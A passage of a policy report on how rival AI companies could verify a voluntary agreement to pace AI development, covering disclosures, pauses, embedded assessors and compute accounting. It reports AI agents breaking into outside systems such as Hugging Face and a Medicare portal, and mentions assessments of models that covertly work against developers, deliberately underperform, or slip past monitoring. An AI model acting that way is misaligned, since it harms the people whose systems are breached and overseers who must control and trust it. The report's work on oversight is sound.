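An incident in June 2026 involving a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, took longer to come out. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it in September. If an agreement had prohibited such intrusions, OpenAI could have honestly told its rivals throughout July that it was complying. Rivals also could not have known whether, between learning of the incident and reporting it, OpenAI was investigating or deciding whether to disclose it.

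After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three of the four break-ins mentioned in the first section, and later the fourth. Spot checks would probably have missed them. If each of the first three had left a trace in only one transcript, someone reading 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of finding any of them.

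Management's assurance is therefore poor evidence of compliance unless the company looks for breaches systematically. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and wants an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. This could help the company learn of a breach much sooner, but its rivals would still have to wait for OpenAI to tell them.

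### Announced pauses as signals

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it was pausing internal work on Astra, an unreleased model, until that work met stricter security controls. The company thought Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused some work in which its frontier models could run code or reach the internet. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that the company had paused two weeks of deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and was still holding back its largest planned run of this type.

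The pause on Astra is some evidence that OpenAI takes its own policy seriously. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused Astra when it only suspected that Astra had reached this level, although it did not stop all work on frontier models.

OpenAI did not say how much the pauses cost. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, which suggests a real disruption. But OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, since another break-in could have led to lawsuits and lost customers. A company that planned to cheat on a pacing agreement would have had the same reasons. By Spence's condition, the pauses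 are weak evidence of whether OpenAI would slow down for the sake of an agreement with its rivals.

Outsiders could not directly confirm that the training had stopped. An outright lie would have been risky, because many employees would have known and one might have spoken out. A more limited deception, such as moving the same chips to research that the announcement did not cover, would have been easier. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company's power to stop is only a claim until the company has used it or tested it under independent observation. OpenAI reports having used this power, but no independent observer confirmed this publicly.

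Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Its outside partners presumably noticed that the evaluations had stopped, but they could not see the training. Like OpenAI, Anthropic was responding to break-ins by its own models, so it also had reasons to pause that were unrelated to its rivals.

These pauses are still better evidence than the companies' offers to slow down together. The Future of Life Institute notes that each offer depends on several companies in several countries stopping at once under verifiable terms, and that no company has committed to going first. The offers also do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. In August, OpenAI accepted at least some delay without waiting for other companies. It could have made the signal much stronger by letting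 an outside assessor read the records of what its chips were doing during those two weeks.

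## Field trials: outside assessors inside AI companies

When OpenAI and Anthropic said in August 2026 that they had paused some of their training, rivals could not verify the claim. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access to its internal systems, records or staff, could have checked it. The external auditor called for in the White House Accord could work this way, but does not have to. Since 2025, AI companies have tried several kinds of outside assessment, with very different rules about what assessors may see and publish.

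### Testing a rival's released models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own tests for misalignment on each other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic ran these tests through OpenAI's developer API, and each company relaxed some of its safety filters so that the other's tests could run.

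Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with clearly harmful requests more readily than they had expected. OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's best public models on most of the tests. But Anthropic had built its testing tools for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with them in about 6 per cent of conversations. Anthropic also could not use tests that require access to a model's private reasoning. The researchers therefore gave little weight to exact comparisons. The two companies exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings.

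The main problem for a pacing agreement is that each company tested only models the other had already released. OpenAI launched GPT-5 between the tests and the reports, so Anthropic did not test the model that mattered most to the race at the time. Neither company saw the other's training runs, internal use of AI or computers, so a developer could do well in such an exchange while breaking a limit on training.

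The tests also depend on the rival's consent. In the same month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, according to Cybernews' *Anthropic pulls the plug on OpenAI’s access to Claude models*. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests, but a company that wanted to hide something could withdraw that access too.

### Reading what a company does not publish

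METR has used unpublished evidence to review several of Anthropic's risk reports. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Anthropic also told METR how much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods) had grown from one model to the next. The public could not have checked this growth, which a pacing agreement might well limit.

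In early 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted version and commented publicly on the redactions, so readers did not have to rely on Anthropic alone to judge whether the missing passages mattered. Another METR review covered the automation of AI research, the main worry behind the pacing proposals. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's case rested substantially on internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how its staff used AI models. METR had seen only some of this evidence.

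Competitors have also accepted the same assessor at least once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside their companies. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted in the report, none of the four had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

OpenAI has twice let outsiders work on its premises for short periods. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days there to form their own view of what the agents had done. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the start of their account. This is the closest anyone has come to an independent check of a developer's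 explanation after a serious incident. However, the investigators could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public information, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Reuters. The researchers said the main conclusions had not changed.

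The other visit was a pilot of embedded assessment, from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. On site, OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers, who used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. The researchers found gaps in the monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood did not verify the fixes.

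OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not disclose what it had redacted, although they could in some earlier evaluations. They had agreed to these terms, and UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* notes that the pilot was not meant to give the public a full picture. The pilot helped OpenAI find faults it had missed, but a rival learned only that there had been faults and that OpenAI said it had fixed the important ones. A short return visit by the researchers could have tested that claim.

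### The September pledges and what followed

When Amodei and Altman pledged "employee-like access" in September 2026, Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But two people quoted anonymously in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

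Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models are off limits. METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

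On these terms, Anthropic has largely kept its promise, though so far with only one assessor. It gives assessors three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation at the lowest level, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, which has more limited access and publication rights than METR.

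OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the terms, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises all four agreements.

| Assessor | What it examines | Staff, length and output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
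| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second assessment of monitoring planned | One training run in the first phase; METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss after training | An assessment in the same first phase |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Embedded researchers who report mainly to OpenAI's staff and publish some lessons as they go |

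OpenAI calls this a first phase and says longer engagements will follow. All four can publish their findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can see only evidence about agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold some of that evidence for technical, security or commercial reasons, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI approves, but it can suggest others.

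Critics say this is far from employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He had been the company's technical contact for the outside evaluators after the Hugging Face attack.

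OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are assessing. This is a reasonable defence of the METR assessment, for which samples from the training run are probably more useful than office messages. But it does not show that OpenAI kept its pledge, because an ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without asking permission. This difference in access would matter more in a pacing agreement, since evidence of a hidden run would probably lie outside the run that OpenAI had selected for review.

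### Who pays, who asks and who edits

An assessor is useful to rivals only if they believe it would report a breach. Payment is the most obvious reason for doubt. METR accepts no funding from the large AI developers but uses their models free of charge, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It also took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. It seeks donations instead, and METR (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase of their work together, although Anthropic thinks a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such assessments.

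Assessors can also have non-financial ties to the companies they assess. Clubic reports that critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt METR's independence because it and Anthropic both have close links to the AI safety movement. A company that chooses its assessor can also choose a different one the next year, so an assessor that wants to keep its access may soften its findings without anyone asking it to.

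In the two-laboratory example, suppose an assessor holds back half of its true alarms and half of its false ones. The detection rate then falls from 0.60 to 0.30 and the false alarm rate from 0.10 to 0.05. To deter cheating, the laboratories would have to extend the suspension from four quarters to eight. If they knew about the assessor's reluctance, they could do this, and their average payoff would rise slightly, from 2.53 to 2.59. But if they did not know and kept the four-quarter suspension, a laboratory would gain by cheating.

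The choice of questions can bias the result even if the assessor is honest. Apollo will assess four claims agreed with OpenAI, including that training did not reward models for undermining human control. None of them concerns the pace of development. METR has more freedom at Anthropic, where it can comment on the company's risks and practices in general. In a pacing agreement, the parties would need to agree on the questions before any of them came under suspicion, because each company would otherwise prefer questions it expected to pass.

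Redactions are also likely to affect pacing more than other subjects. Anthropic treats details of its computing and training as commercially sensitive, and these details would show whether it had kept to a limit. METR's right to criticise redactions helps, because a company that removed something important would risk a public complaint. OpenAI did not face that risk under the terms of the July pilot.

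None of these arrangements gives findings directly to rivals, who have to wait for the public report. The companies have been more concerned with keeping information from competitors. The Indian Express reported that the companies had discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees.

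METR could still serve a joint agreement despite such a barrier. Each team could send the other company only a verdict, such as "within the limit", and keep the evidence to itself. (Whether competition law would allow this is a separate question.) The other company would then have to trust the team's judgment, and could not use the evidence to learn how a cheat might have fooled the team.

### Employees as witnesses

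Employees may know things that a company's documents leave out. If a research group has broken a limit without telling management, an assessor who can talk to the group might learn of the breach before the executives do.

Whether interviews can reveal a hidden training run depends on who chooses the interviewees. Suppose 30 of a company's 1,000 technical employees know about such a run. If an assessor interviews 20 employees at random, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one knows about it. If the company chooses the 20, the chance could be zero. Even an employee who knows may say nothing with a manager in the room, which is why METR has asked developers to allow private interviews.

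Under an additional rule in its agreement, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and mistakes, and a formal confirmation is better evidence than a casual remark because the company has to answer for it. But the rule also lets OpenAI keep an inconvenient fact out of the report if Apollo cannot establish it independently, and readers will learn only that something is missing. How much they should infer from a refusal depends on how often OpenAI refuses for innocent reasons, which nobody outside the company yet knows.

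Employees can also come forward uninvited. Suppose each of the 30 who know about the hidden run has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 79 per cent. If fear of dismissal halves each person's chance of reporting it, the overall chance falls to 53 per cent. A company could also lower this chance by telling fewer people, but a large training run is hard to manage with only a few staff.

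Apollo is nearly useless as a confidential channel for whistleblowers, because if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts its team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI's dismissal of three employees who worked on safety, including Korbak, may also discourage others from reporting concerns, whatever the reasons for the dismissals.

The law only partly protects employees who report concerns. California's frontier AI law protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of that law, to the authorities or their superiors. But a company could secretly exceed a voluntary limit without creating such a danger or breaking the law, and the law does not list embedded assessors among the people to whom employees can safely report. A pacing agreement could fill part of this gap by requiring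 each company to promise in its employment contracts not to punish anyone for reporting a suspected breach to the assessor. The assessors may need protection too. According to РБК-Україна, more than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for it, along with independence and broad access to models.

Some employee reports will be wrong, because an employee may misunderstand a project or resent a manager. An assessor who is already inside the company can compare a report with the training records in a few days. Without an assessor, the employee's main alternative is the press, where a false accusation could lead rivals to abandon the agreement before anyone has checked the claim.

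### What an assessor could certify

The access that companies have granted so far suggests how much an embedded assessor could contribute to a pacing agreement.

| Claim | Could an assessor certify it? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A particular training run stopped on a certain date | Yes | The run's logs and saved versions of the model |
| A particular unreleased model is below an agreed level of ability | Mostly | Freedom to test the model, and ways to notice if it underperforms on purpose |
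| AI systems do no more than an agreed share of the company's research | Partly | Records of use, staff surveys and an agreed measure |
| A breach had the cause that the company gives | Often | Messages and logs from the time, and private interviews |
| Senior managers did not know about it | Sometimes | The same, including the managers' own messages |
| The company has no other large training run | No | A complete account of its computing power |
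| The company will comply next year | No | None exists |

Assessors do best when the company has shown them something definite. METR's assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is close to what the first row requires, although it is about misalignment.

The claim that no other run exists is much harder to check, because the assessor has to know about everything the company might have left out. Six people cannot do this by reading documents. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argued that a team of this size would spend most of its time keeping up with internal reports. Anthropic compares embedded assessors to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but Krell noted that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them.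 More assessors would help, but they would still need an independent measurement of the company's computing power to know whether they had missed a data centre.

The assessments are also slow. Apollo's team will work for four months, and the summary of the July pilot took ten weeks to appear. A company that started a forbidden run just after an assessment could finish it before rivals read the next report. An assessor who is always present could send rivals a short verdict every month and leave the full report for later.

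The verdict would need a third option besides compliance and breach, for cases where the assessor could not get the evidence. Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess. Treating such gaps as compliance would help companies that cheat, but treating them all as breaches would punish companies with genuine trade secrets. One solution is to give the company a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, to prove the point another way, and to raise an alarm only if the company fails to do so.

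## Engineering studies: checking computing power, training runs and research

An embedded assessor looking for a company's undisclosed training runs needs an independent measure of its computing power. Engineers have proposed several ways to get one, mostly for treaties, where a government might spend heavily on cheating. Companies have fewer means of deception, so a method that is too weak for a treaty may still be good enough for an agreement among companies.

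Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, break the problem into steps. Suppose a company claims that it has trained no model above an agreed limit on computing. An assessor would then:

1. locate the company's AI chips and make sure that none of them leaves unnoticed;
2. rule out sites that could not support a large training run;
3. check what the chips at the remaining sites are doing;
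4. show that the chip-hours still unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden run. (A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.)

### Finding the chips

The simplest method is to send inspectors to count the chips and install security cameras. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately. Inspectors can count chips only at sites they know about, so they would compare their total with the chip manufacturers' sales records. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so following chips from the factory is easier than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would also need cloud providers' customer records, because a developer could rent chips through a subsidiary.

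A chip could also report its location by answering signed messages from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The method reveals only the chip's approximate location, and nobody has to enter the building. But it requires new chips or an added processor, and if the owner can extract the chip's secret key, another machine can answer in its place.

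Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small sites too.

### From chips to operations

Suppose a pacing agreement limits each training run to 3 × 10²⁶ operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. A company reports that it used 100,000 chips for 80 days (6.9 million seconds). Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so they achieve only a share of this maximum, called utilisation. The company reports utilisation of 40 per cent.

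total = chips × maximum speed × time × utilisation

total = 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 6.9 million × 0.40 = 2.8 × 10²⁶

The run is therefore 8 per cent below the limit. But if the true utilisation was 45 per cent, the total was 3.1 × 10²⁶ and the company broke the agreement. Inspectors can count chips and days fairly exactly, but utilisation depends on software they may not see.

If verifiers know only that a training run achieved between 30 and 50 per cent of the chips' peak performance, they can clear any run on these chips that lasted less than 69 days and prove a breach for any that lasted more than 116. They cannot tell whether a run between those lengths broke the limit. A company that achieved 50 per cent could exceed the limit by two-thirds before verifiers could prove a breach from its chips and running time alone.

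Training records narrow the range. A common rule of thumb for large language models is that training takes six operations per parameter (a learned number in the model) per token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). Training a model with a trillion parameters on 46 trillion tokens would have taken about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations, which matches the company's report. Developers guard their parameter and token counts closely, so probably only an assessor would see them.

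The next table shows how much this second estimate could help. It assumes that the assessor raises an alarm whenever the estimated total exceeds the limit, and that errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 per cent without the training records and 3 per cent with them.

| True total, as a share of the limit | Chance of an alarm, 10% error | Chance of an alarm, 3% error |
|---|---|---|
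| 80% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |
| 92% (the company's report) | 20% | 0.2% |
| 105% | 68% | 94% |
| 110% | 82% | 99.9% |
| 150% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Even the poor estimate detects a large breach. For an honest company near the limit, it would give a false alarm one time in five. Companies could avoid most false alarms by planning their runs for 80 per cent of the limit, but their pace would then be somewhat slower than they agreed to.

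### Accounting for the other chips

A company with a compliant run on 100,000 chips may own many more. If it owns 500,000, they provide 1.08 billion chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. At 50 per cent utilisation, a run above the limit needs at least 167 million chip-hours, or 15 per cent of the total. If an assessor can account for more than 85 per cent, the company cannot have completed a forbidden run within the quarter. The company could instead spread the run over a year and hide only 4 per cent per quarter, so the assessor would have to account for over 96 per cent and keep a running total of the chip-hours left unexplained.

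The accounting starts with the company's own logs of which job used which chips. To guard against later rewriting, the assessor can collect a digital fingerprint of each log and each saved version of a model. A fingerprint is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The company signs the fingerprint and keeps the file. In a dispute, the company produces the file and the assessor checks that it still matches the fingerprint. A match proves that the log hasn't changed since the company signed it, but the company can sign a log that was false from the start.

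To catch false entries, the assessor can repeat some of the logged work. It picks a segment at random, loads the model as it was at the start of that segment, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the model the company saved at the end. If the company used 15 per cent of its chip-hours for a hidden run and logged them as something else, 20 random segments would have a more than 96 per cent chance of including at least one false entry. If the share was 4 per cent, the chance would be 56 per cent with 20 segments and 98 per cent with 100.

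Rerunning the segments takes very little computing power. Finding somewhere to run them is harder, because the assessor needs the company's code, data and model. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that all parties trust not to leak secrets, and call this "a tall order".

Inspectors can use electricity data to check whether chips are in use without reading any code. An idle chip draws much less power than a busy one, so a company could not plausibly claim that 100,000 chips were idle if its meters showed heavy power use. It is harder to tell from power alone what busy chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might eventually be able to do this if they had temporary access to the code, which would let them learn the pattern of power use for each kind of work.

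Network traffic is more revealing, because chips constantly send each other model updates during training, whereas chips that answer users' questions mainly send out text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group that produces 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each sends out 0.4 megabytes a second, so a limit of one megabyte a second would not slow it. But a single full update to a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take 23 days to leave the group. Training methods that compress the updates or send them less often would make the limit less effective. The chips could also still generate text for training another model.

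### Proving a property without showing the model

Confidential computing lets a company prove something about a model without handing the model over. Some Nvidia chips can already run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read, then sign a statement of which program they ran. The company and its rivals first agree on a program, such as one that tests a model's ability to do AI research and reports only whether the score is below a limit. The company then loads its encrypted model, and the rivals load their encrypted test questions. Everyone sees the result, but neither side sees what the other loaded.

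The rivals still have to know that the company loaded the right model. The fingerprint of the model in the sealed area should match the one in the training log or that of the model in use. Even then, the proof covers only that model, and its value depends on the quality of the test. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand a government determined to break into them.

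A more ambitious design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, attaches a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. The casing can destroy the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

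| Method | Innocent cause of an alarm | What stays hidden | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mainly access** | | | |
| Counting chips | Chips away for repair or in transit | What the chips do | Ready |
| Company logs | Crashed jobs, gaps in recording | Anything that the log describes falsely | Companies already keep logs |
| Repeating a sample | Small rounding differences between chips | Work on undeclared chips | Small pilots |
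| Measuring power | A rush of users, or a scientific simulation | The purpose of the work | Research |
| **New or modified hardware** | | | |
| Chips that report their location | A slow or broken connection | What the chips do | Needs more secure chips |
| Limiting network speed | Few, if the limit leaves room for ordinary traffic | What the text is for | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
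| Confidential computing | A software update that changes the fingerprint | Other models | Simple versions exist |
| Secure processor on each chip | A hardware fault that looks like tampering | Work on chips without one | Needs years of development |

### What a computing limit misses

All these methods count or classify operations, but developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public training text of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a fixed budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better text made training 12 times as efficient and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about one forty-fourth of the operations it would have needed in 2019 for the same result. A computing limit would have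 had to fall by almost half every year to offset these gains. The experiment used millions of times fewer operations than a frontier model does and tested the models on fairly easy questions, so the rate at the frontier could be quite different.

A limit on training runs also leaves out much of the computing done after the main run (pretraining), including reinforcement learning and the extra computing a model uses to reason before it answers. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that agreements may eventually have to cover both. An agreement could count reinforcement learning towards the limit, but this would be harder to check because much of that work is generating text, which the model also does when serving customers.

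### Checking limits on research

The parties could also restrict research that improves efficiency, to stop these gains from eroding a computing limit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check such restrictions. The main difficulty is that some research needs very little equipment. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic ideas behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these ideas with computing equivalent to fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10²¹ operations. That is one three-hundred-thousandth of the limit in the example above, so counting chip-hours would not reveal it.

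Secret research gets easier to detect as it approaches practical use, because a company has to test a promising idea on many more chips before it can rely on it. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the benefit of some of the most important ideas depends on scale. The number of people to watch is also manageable. Scher estimates that there are roughly tens of thousands of researchers worldwide who matter for frontier AI, and a single company employs far fewer.

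If AI agents do the research, a company can copy them at will and run the smaller ones on ordinary computers, where they are harder to find than human researchers. But an assessor can read everything the agents write without raising the legal and moral objections that constant surveillance of employees would. The assessor could also measure how much computing power a company gives its own agents, though an increase would be ambiguous because the agents may be working on products or safety.

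Scher lists 28 mechanisms in all. Companies could not use some of them, such as search warrants and sting operations, but several would fit a voluntary agreement:

- The company registers its research plans in advance, so an assessor can compare its later work with them.
- An AI system reads all the company's code and reports only suspected violations, which keeps trade secrets from human inspectors.
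- Several employees from different divisions each sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way.
- An assessor tests new models for improvements that the declared research does not explain.

None of these methods is reliable by itself. If a company starts 5,000 computing jobs a day and the AI reviewer wrongly flags 1 per cent, inspectors have 4,500 false alarms to clear every quarter. Someone also has to make sure that the reviewer sees all the code and that nobody has manipulated it. Unexplained improvement may come from a permitted discovery that worked unusually well. Scher expects a legal ban to cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, an estimate he calls speculative, but a voluntary agreement would lack the threat of prison.

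### Are inspectors enough?

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that these checks require no new technology. It proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies and can read, but not change, internal messages, code, work logs and records of computing use. Most AI companies already record much of what their employees and chips do, so giving inspectors access may be simple. AI agents could search the records for suspicious activity. Inspectors could then look first at the jobs that use the most computing and at how long agents work without supervision.

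The usual objection is that no company would expose its secrets to a rival's inspectors. AI Frontiers replies that the secrets already leak through staff who change jobs, published research and spies. This may be true of what a determined government can steal, but companies still act as if they have much to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access even for independent assessors. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* attributes the lack of full employee-like access largely to the companies' need to protect intellectual property.

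In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the US government to speed up the development of verification technology so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain, however, that pacing AI development would do more good than harm. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes work already under way. Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification tools and would benefit from demand for them, is developing a pilot that repeats computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another firm, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed of H100 servers that a government-funded team tries to defeat. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, so its results should be more informative than a developer's demonstration.

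The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors' access can often substitute for technology that is not ready, and AI Frontiers expects governments to use the time gained from a slowdown to develop better tools. Amodo wants its tools to work alongside audits and whistleblowers. The camps disagree mainly about how much access the parties will grant, which engineering cannot settle.

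Neither inspection of company records nor the new verification tools have had a realistic test. No company has opened all its records to outside inspectors, and a pilot on one rack is weak evidence that a tool would work in a data centre with 100,000 chips. Inspectors with full access to logs, power meters and chip purchases could probably verify a limit on large training runs at a few American companies without new tools, since a hidden run would have to use a noticeable share of a company's chips. They would be less reliable at detecting forbidden research. New tools would help most where a company refuses to let anyone read its code, or where there is no inspector all the parties trust.

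### Published measures of pace

Rivals could measure how good a model is instead of checking what goes into it. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published data for this purpose. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed comparing developers by their models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. He also proposed common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", that developers would not cross until they had better ways to monitor AI behaviour.

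OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token in the test text. A perfect predictor would score 0. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 per cent at 0.99 to 47 per cent at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

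In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the 13 published scores for METR. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automated research.

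Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement behind this curve unless OpenAI shares the test text, which comes from its own code. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test set is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. The chart also places models by release date, so it does not show how long OpenAI used them internally before release.

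Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, each with a total score of 1,040 nats (about 1,500 bits). If one company's system splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,600, their average scores per token are 0.80 and 0.65 nats. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would seem closer to a common limit than they are. Dividing the total score by the length of the text in bytes solves this. If the passage has 6,000 bytes, both models score 0.25 bits per byte.

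Microsoft has already shown that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and reported a score of 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. No conversion was needed because Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI.

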